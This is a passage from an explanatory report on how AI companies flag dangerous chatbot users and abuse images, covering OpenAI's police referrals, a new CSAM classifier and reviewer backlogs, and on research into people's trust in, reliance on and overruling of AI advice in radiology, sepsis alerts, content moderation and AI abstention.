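Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a wrongful report, and a referral to the police has a one in five chance of preventing it. Staff should then refer anyone whose probability of attacking is above about 0.5%, even though only about one in 200 users just above that threshold would have attacked anyone. People can therefore agree about how dangerous a user seems and still disagree about calling the police, because they weigh the two harms differently or disagree about how likely the police are to prevent an attack.

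In practice, nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably from a conversation. "Imminent and credible" is a verbal threshold that two reviewers may interpret differently. The more flexible criteria should reduce missed threats but increase wrongful reports. OpenAI has not published data on either.

A Brazilian case that OpenAI cites to show the benefits of referral also illustrates the risk. According to Rijo, Brazilian authorities accused a 36-year-old farmer of spending two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

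If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies might show whether the conversation was a piece of fiction or whether the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to read the surrounding conversation for this reason, and a court would need the same context.

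The case also cannot be one of the more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. The dates imply that the man was already in custody around 20 June, so OpenAI must have contacted the FBI before the quarter began. The company's other example is a cyberstalking case in Florida. Two news stories can show that referrals sometimes lead to police action, but not how often referrals are justified.

### A classifier that flags fewer harmless images

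Child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries, so reviewers who have confirmed an image have less doubt about whether to report it. The main difficulty is finding the images. Hash matching catches copies of known images, but only a classifier can detect new ones. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes how the company uses both methods, including a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Thorn reports that in 2025 its software flagged more than 3.8 million files on its customers' platforms as suspected new material and matched nearly 1.5 million to known material.

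OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new image classifier on 16 November 2026. From an evaluation on images uploaded by users, the company estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). It follows that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 flagged images were abusive before, the new tool would find the same 100 among 520, raising precision from 10% to 19%.

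Reviewers therefore have nearly half as many images to look at. The new tool found as many abusive images as the old one, but this comparison can't show how many both tools missed. The benefit may differ on other platforms, where users upload different images.

Three companies that tested the classifier early reported results, but each measured something different:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the flags with high confidence as new abuse material. This is the precision at a strict threshold.
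- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is the sensitivity for one type of material.

The classifier also estimates whether an image is AI-generated. People make the final decision, since organisations that want free access must be able to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains. Other tools help reviewers decide which flagged images to look at first. Google's Content Safety API gives each image or video a review priority, according to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, and Thorn has introduced labels for the most severe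 suspected cases.

When it released the classifier, OpenAI published test results in a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, call this rare in a field where platforms have depended on a few classifiers with little public evidence that they work. A platform that knows a classifier's error rates can estimate how many reviewers it needs and choose its threshold accordingly.

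When a user tries to find abuse material, ChatGPT now interrupts with a warning and directs them to specialist help. OpenAI deletes the conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A mistaken 24-hour suspension does much less harm than a mistaken report to the police, so the company can reasonably suspend a user on weaker evidence.

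### When reviewers cannot keep up

Flagging a message helps only if someone reads it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, from December 2026, reports that a tiny team must review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI's description of its review process gives no waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how long flagged messages typically wait or whether the most urgent are read sooner.

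Even a small shortage of reviewers can cause long delays. If software flags 1,000 conversations a day and the team can read 900, 3,000 will be waiting after 30 days. A new one will then wait more than three days if the team reads them in order. For an imminent threat, that may be as bad as never detecting it. Reading the most serious flags first would help, but only if the software ranks them correctly, and the lowest-ranked conversations might never be reviewed.

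The company could instead raise the detection threshold until the team can review every flagged conversation. The backlog would disappear, but some conversations that reviewers would have read late would now go unread, and nobody would know how many of those contained a threat. Hiring more reviewers or using a more precise detector would be better. If a new detector reduced false alarms enough to cut total flags by 48%, as the image classifier did, the team in this example would receive 520 conversations a day and could easily keep up.

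### Privacy and the reviewers' welfare

Every false alarm also means that a stranger reads a private conversation. A former reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's report felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living. Because threats are probably rare among chatbot users, most of the people whose conversations reviewers read will have done nothing dangerous. OpenAI limits this intrusion by restricting reviewers' access to user information and requiring confidentiality.

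OpenAI also has people read conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. Drawing on leaked documents, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read users' prompts to help improve the company's models, and that the prompts can contain sensitive personal information. The programme employs hundreds of outside contractors, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). OpenAI anonymises the conversations but acknowledges that some sensitive details may remain visible. A more accurate threat detector would not reduce this kind of review.

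The work can also harm the people who do it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes the difficult conditions of outsourced workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Thomas and colleagues hope that LLMs will spare raters some of the worst content, but they did not measure raters' well-being. The effect depends on which cases the LLM takes over. Rapid escalation would remove the most clearly harmful items from the raters' queue. Pre-filtering removes harmless items, so the remaining content is worse on average; in Google's live queue, it would have raised the share of harmful items from about 10% to 16%. If raters used the time saved to read more reports, they would see about 60% more harmful content a day.

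## Surveys and other measures of trust

Trust in an AI system can mean three things. Stated trust is how much people say they trust the system, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. Reliance is how often they follow its answers. Warranted reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Only warranted reliance consistently improves decisions, but it is the hardest to measure because researchers need to know the right answers.

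### When reliance rises and accuracy falls

Suppose a radiologist judges 100 scans as normal or suspicious and initially disagrees with an AI on 20 of them. The AI is right on 8 of the 20 and the radiologist on 12. They agree on the other 80 scans and are right on 76 of them. The radiologist sometimes switches to the AI's answer, and does so more often after a year of working with it.

| | First month | A year later |
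| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the AI where it is right (8 scans) | 6 | 8 |
| Follows the AI where it is wrong (12 scans) | 2 | 8 |
| Reliance on the 20 disputed scans | 40% | 80% |
| Correct decisions on all 100 scans | 92 | 88 |

Reliance has doubled, but the radiologist now makes four more mistakes and does no better than without the AI.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports an extreme version of this effect. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, participants almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect but did not remove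 it.

Stated trust can also differ from reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians gave some versions of an AI's advice lower trust ratings than the Centor score, a well-known clinical rule, but were more likely to agree with the AI. A survey alone could make clinicians seem more sceptical than they are in practice.

### What radiologists say and what they overrule

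Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, all of whom had used AI. All 18 said saving time was important in deciding whether to use a system, and 17 said the same of accuracy. Fifteen wanted people to keep overseeing the AI. Sixteen said the institution behind a system influenced their trust, while 11 mentioned peer-reviewed evidence. Seven worried about becoming too dependent on AI, and four raised the possibility of job losses. These are counts of the radiologists who brought up each topic, so the others did not necessarily disagree.

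Many of these radiologists raised an objection that applies directly to deferral. They said that an AI working without supervision would have to detect every possible finding. A tool for prostate scans, for example, might miss a rectal cancer on the same image.

In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, 17 radiologists rated their confidence in AI as a companion reader at 5.4 out of 10 on average. Thirteen thought AI could not replace radiologists. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a survey of 1,041 radiologists and trainees, 37% of whom named a lack of trust among "stakeholders" as an obstacle to AI. That question does not separate radiologists' own trust from other people's, since stakeholders may include patients and managers.

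Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, recorded readers' opinions of Google's AI and their decisions to overrule it. They used past exams of 50,000 British women and replaced the second reader with the AI. Pairs of readers then settled disagreements between the AI and the first reader and, at one of the two centres, also reviewed cases that both had marked for recall.

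The pairs of readers overruled the AI on 93 women who should have been recalled. Doctors diagnosed 80 of these women's cancers only later, between screenings or at the next round. The readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of these 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they reviewed in the AI group.

Some of this distrust was justified. The AI marked areas as suspicious, but for 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a known location, it had not marked the cancer correctly. For another 24, it had marked only the cancer, and the readers still overruled it.

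The readers' scepticism prevented far more errors than it caused. The reported specificities imply that the review cancelled about 3,900 false recalls by the AI or the first reader. But it also removed most of the AI's potential to find cancers earlier. Of the cancers later diagnosed between screenings, the AI or the first reader had flagged 32% before the review, and only 9% were still due for recall after it.

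### Which arrangements patients accept

Several surveys have asked patients who they think should read their medical images. *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* (Singh, Crean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed patients at an Irish breast clinic in 2024. *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms* (Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed women at an American screening clinic in 2023, and about 15% of those invited took part. *Patient Views on the Use of AI for Chest X-Ray Assessment* (Kyeremeh, Anderson and colleagues) surveyed patients at a Scottish hospital in 2022.

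| Survey | Respondents | Favour AI with a radiologist | Accept AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singh and colleagues | 1,534 breast clinic patients | 61.0% | 10.4% |
| Ozcan and colleagues | 518 screening patients | 71.0% | 4.4% |
| Kyeremeh and colleagues | 163 chest X-ray patients | 92.6% | 4.9% |

The middle column is not directly comparable across the surveys because the Irish patients could accept several arrangements or none, while the Scottish patients chose between AI as an aid, AI alone and no AI. But support for AI alone was low in all three surveys.

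Two thirds of the Irish patients would still prefer a radiologist if the AI were more accurate, and three quarters would if it were more efficient. The American patients were more willing to act on an AI's warning. If only the AI found something suspicious, 92.6% would probably or definitely have further tests, compared with 94.2% if only the radiologist did. However, 89% wanted a radiologist to check an AI's finding before they scheduled those tests.

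Patients' views of triage depend on what the word means. In the Scottish survey, 70.3% approved of AI deciding which X-rays radiologists should look at first. In Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, "triage" meant that specialists would examine only mammograms above very low risk. This kind of triage, which is deferral in the strict sense, was much less popular.

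Pearce and colleagues asked 802 Australians to choose between pairs of invented screening programmes. The programmes differed in the AI's role, accuracy and ownership, how long results took, and other features. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. Respondents' first preference was two specialists with AI, followed by one specialist with AI, then deferral, then AI alone.

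Respondents would accept AI with one specialist instead of two if results came 10 days sooner. To accept deferral, they would need results 21 days sooner, which is impossible because the usual wait is two weeks. By the same estimates, greater accuracy could make up for deferral only if the AI improved roughly from outperforming 71% of radiologists to outperforming all of them.

These averages combine very different views. About 40% of the respondents cared mainly about accuracy and had no strong preference about the AI's role, while 42% were strongly opposed to AI. The researchers predict that introducing AI in an unpopular form could reduce participation by up to 22%. Actual behaviour may change less than these choices suggest, since few women have dropped out of trials of AI in screening, but those trials may have used AI in a more popular form.

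In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, women who liked deferral argued that humans could keep control without reading every mammogram. They thought specialists should spend their time on the difficult ones. Others would let an AI read independently only if evidence showed it was 100% accurate, a standard no radiologist meets.

Attitudes also differ between countries. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites a Swedish study that found strong support even for fully autonomous decisions, while studies in Britain, the Netherlands and Italy found less. Most of the women interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* did not want AI even to assist the radiologist.

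The preference for doctors can look smaller when people rate doctors and AI separately. In *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, prostate cancer patients gave radiologists a median trust rating of 8 out of 10 for reading MRI scans, and trained AI a 7. At least half of the patients trusted the AI as much as the radiologist or more. Patients who trust an AI's reading may still want someone else to look at the scan.

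### Clinicians who work with sepsis alerts

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses at one hospital that used the TREWS sepsis alerts, conducted between October 2018 and April 2019. Few of the clinicians understood how the model worked, and some wrongly thought that it only checked measurements against fixed limits, but this did not bother them much. They had learned to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, and through studies and recommendations from colleagues. They also valued being able to question the developers and adjust the alerts.

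The clinicians saw TREWS as a "second pair of eyes" and relied on their own judgment when they disagreed with it. Several feared that colleagues would stop assessing patients themselves. Others worried that regulators might use such systems to impose treatment that the clinician considered wrong.

Clinicians wanted to confirm a sepsis alert at the bedside, but the most useful alert would come before symptoms appear, when they have nothing to check it against. To act that early, they wanted evidence from trials or the experience of seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed an alert.

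*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports survey results that seem to contradict these interviews. Among acute-care clinicians, 79% agreed that understanding how an AI reaches its answers increases trust, and 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. The TREWS users may have needed less explanation because they could judge a particular system by its record. The survey's confidence intervals imply only about 60 respondents, so both percentages are imprecise.

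The TREWS interviews also help explain why clinicians dismiss alerts. The hospital's previous alert followed simple rules, was often wrong, and kept appearing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. One doctor called it "irritating" because it repeatedly prompted clinicians to order the same blood test, even after a clinician had ruled out sepsis. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports similar themes of accuracy and trust in interviews about another system, Sepsis Watch, along with the value of communication between people.

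Staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts, which *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model's errors. The low rate does not prove that staff trusted the model too little. In the Michigan test of the same model, about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis. If the proportion was similar here and staff chose the right alerts, responding to 13% of alerts would have been ideal. To check whether staff chose well, the health system would have to compare sepsis rates between patients whose alerts staff acknowledged and patients whose alerts they ignored.

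### Whether human review makes moderation more legitimate

In the experiment *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), US Facebook users saw moderation decisions with a randomly chosen description of who had made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but their judgments of legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with a decision than on who had made it.

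*Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites evidence that users see expert panels as more legitimate than paid reviewers. This is weak support for deferral as a way to gain users' trust, because platforms usually send difficult posts to paid reviewers rather than expert panels. The paper also describes mixed results on human and AI moderators. Some studies found that users prefer people, who they think recognise emotions better, while others found no significant difference in perceived fairness, transparency or trust.

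Human review therefore may not satisfy someone who thinks the outcome is wrong. People also made the disputed decision in the Tumbler Ridge case. Both papers concern social media, where users may worry less about privacy than they would if a stranger read their chatbot conversations.

The simulations of moderation involved no live moderators, so they did not measure moderators' trust in AI. Google's pilot with highlighted passages recorded raters' accuracy and speed, which can show whether the highlights helped but not whether raters trusted them for the right reasons. A platform could test this by adding misleading highlights to some posts whose correct labels are known and checking how often raters follow them.

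### Whether "I don't know" raises trust

A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes interviews with users of AVA, an AI for policy and development research that does abstain. Users generally preferred an explicit "I don't know" to speculation in important work, but one warned that they would turn to Google if AVA abstained too often. These interviews measured attitudes and did not compare AVA with a version that always answers.

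In an experiment reported in *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023), 108 people decided whether short descriptions referred to a laptop or a jacket. A simulated AI suggested the correct label for the 20 clear descriptions. For the ten ambiguous ones, it suggested the correct label, the wrong label or no label, depending on the group.

| AI's behaviour on ambiguous descriptions | Users' accuracy on them | Trustworthiness rating (1–7) |
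| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggests the correct label | 76% | 5.78 |
| Suggests nothing | 69% | 5.72 |
| Suggests the wrong label | 42% | 5.88 |

Abstaining had no clear effect on how trustworthy the AI seemed, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. It did protect users from bad advice. Users who received wrong labels trusted the AI as much as other users did, and 56% of them thought it had not influenced them.

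*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured only attitudes. The researchers showed 599 people an AI's responses to 18 questions, of which it refused to answer none, two or four. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers less accurate than the right ones. Giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with rare refusals from 1.2 to 1.9 out of 5, but did not significantly help when refusals were frequent.

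Participants' overall rating of the AI, which included its trustworthiness and reliability, was about the same whether or not it refused, except that people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the AI that never refused. Refusing also did not make the AI's other answers seem more accurate.

Participants were right not to infer greater accuracy. Half of the answers were wrong in every group because the refusals replaced equal numbers of right and wrong answers. A useful abstention rule would remove mostly wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show whether people would come to trust an AI whose refusals made its remaining answers more reliable.

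Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. In their experiment, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. One group's AI gave advice every time, while the other's withheld it on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

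| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advises | AI sometimes abstains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between confident and less confident people, although the drop among the less confident could be due to chance. The less confident group was about three times as large, so the two changes nearly cancel out across the whole sample. Confident people who always received advice became less willing to follow it over time, while those whose AI sometimes abstained did not.

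Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that abstaining spares confident people the effort of weighing advice they feel they do not need. These participants did report less mental effort, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. The comparison AI also recommended different but equally good options where the other AI would have abstained, even to people who had already chosen well. The researchers found no evidence that these disagreements put people off, but they had few confident participants, which made such an effect hard to detect.

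Confident participants accepted more advice from the AI that abstained, but their confidence in its recommendations did not rise significantly. Since all the advice was sound, the experiment cannot show whether they would also have accepted more bad advice.
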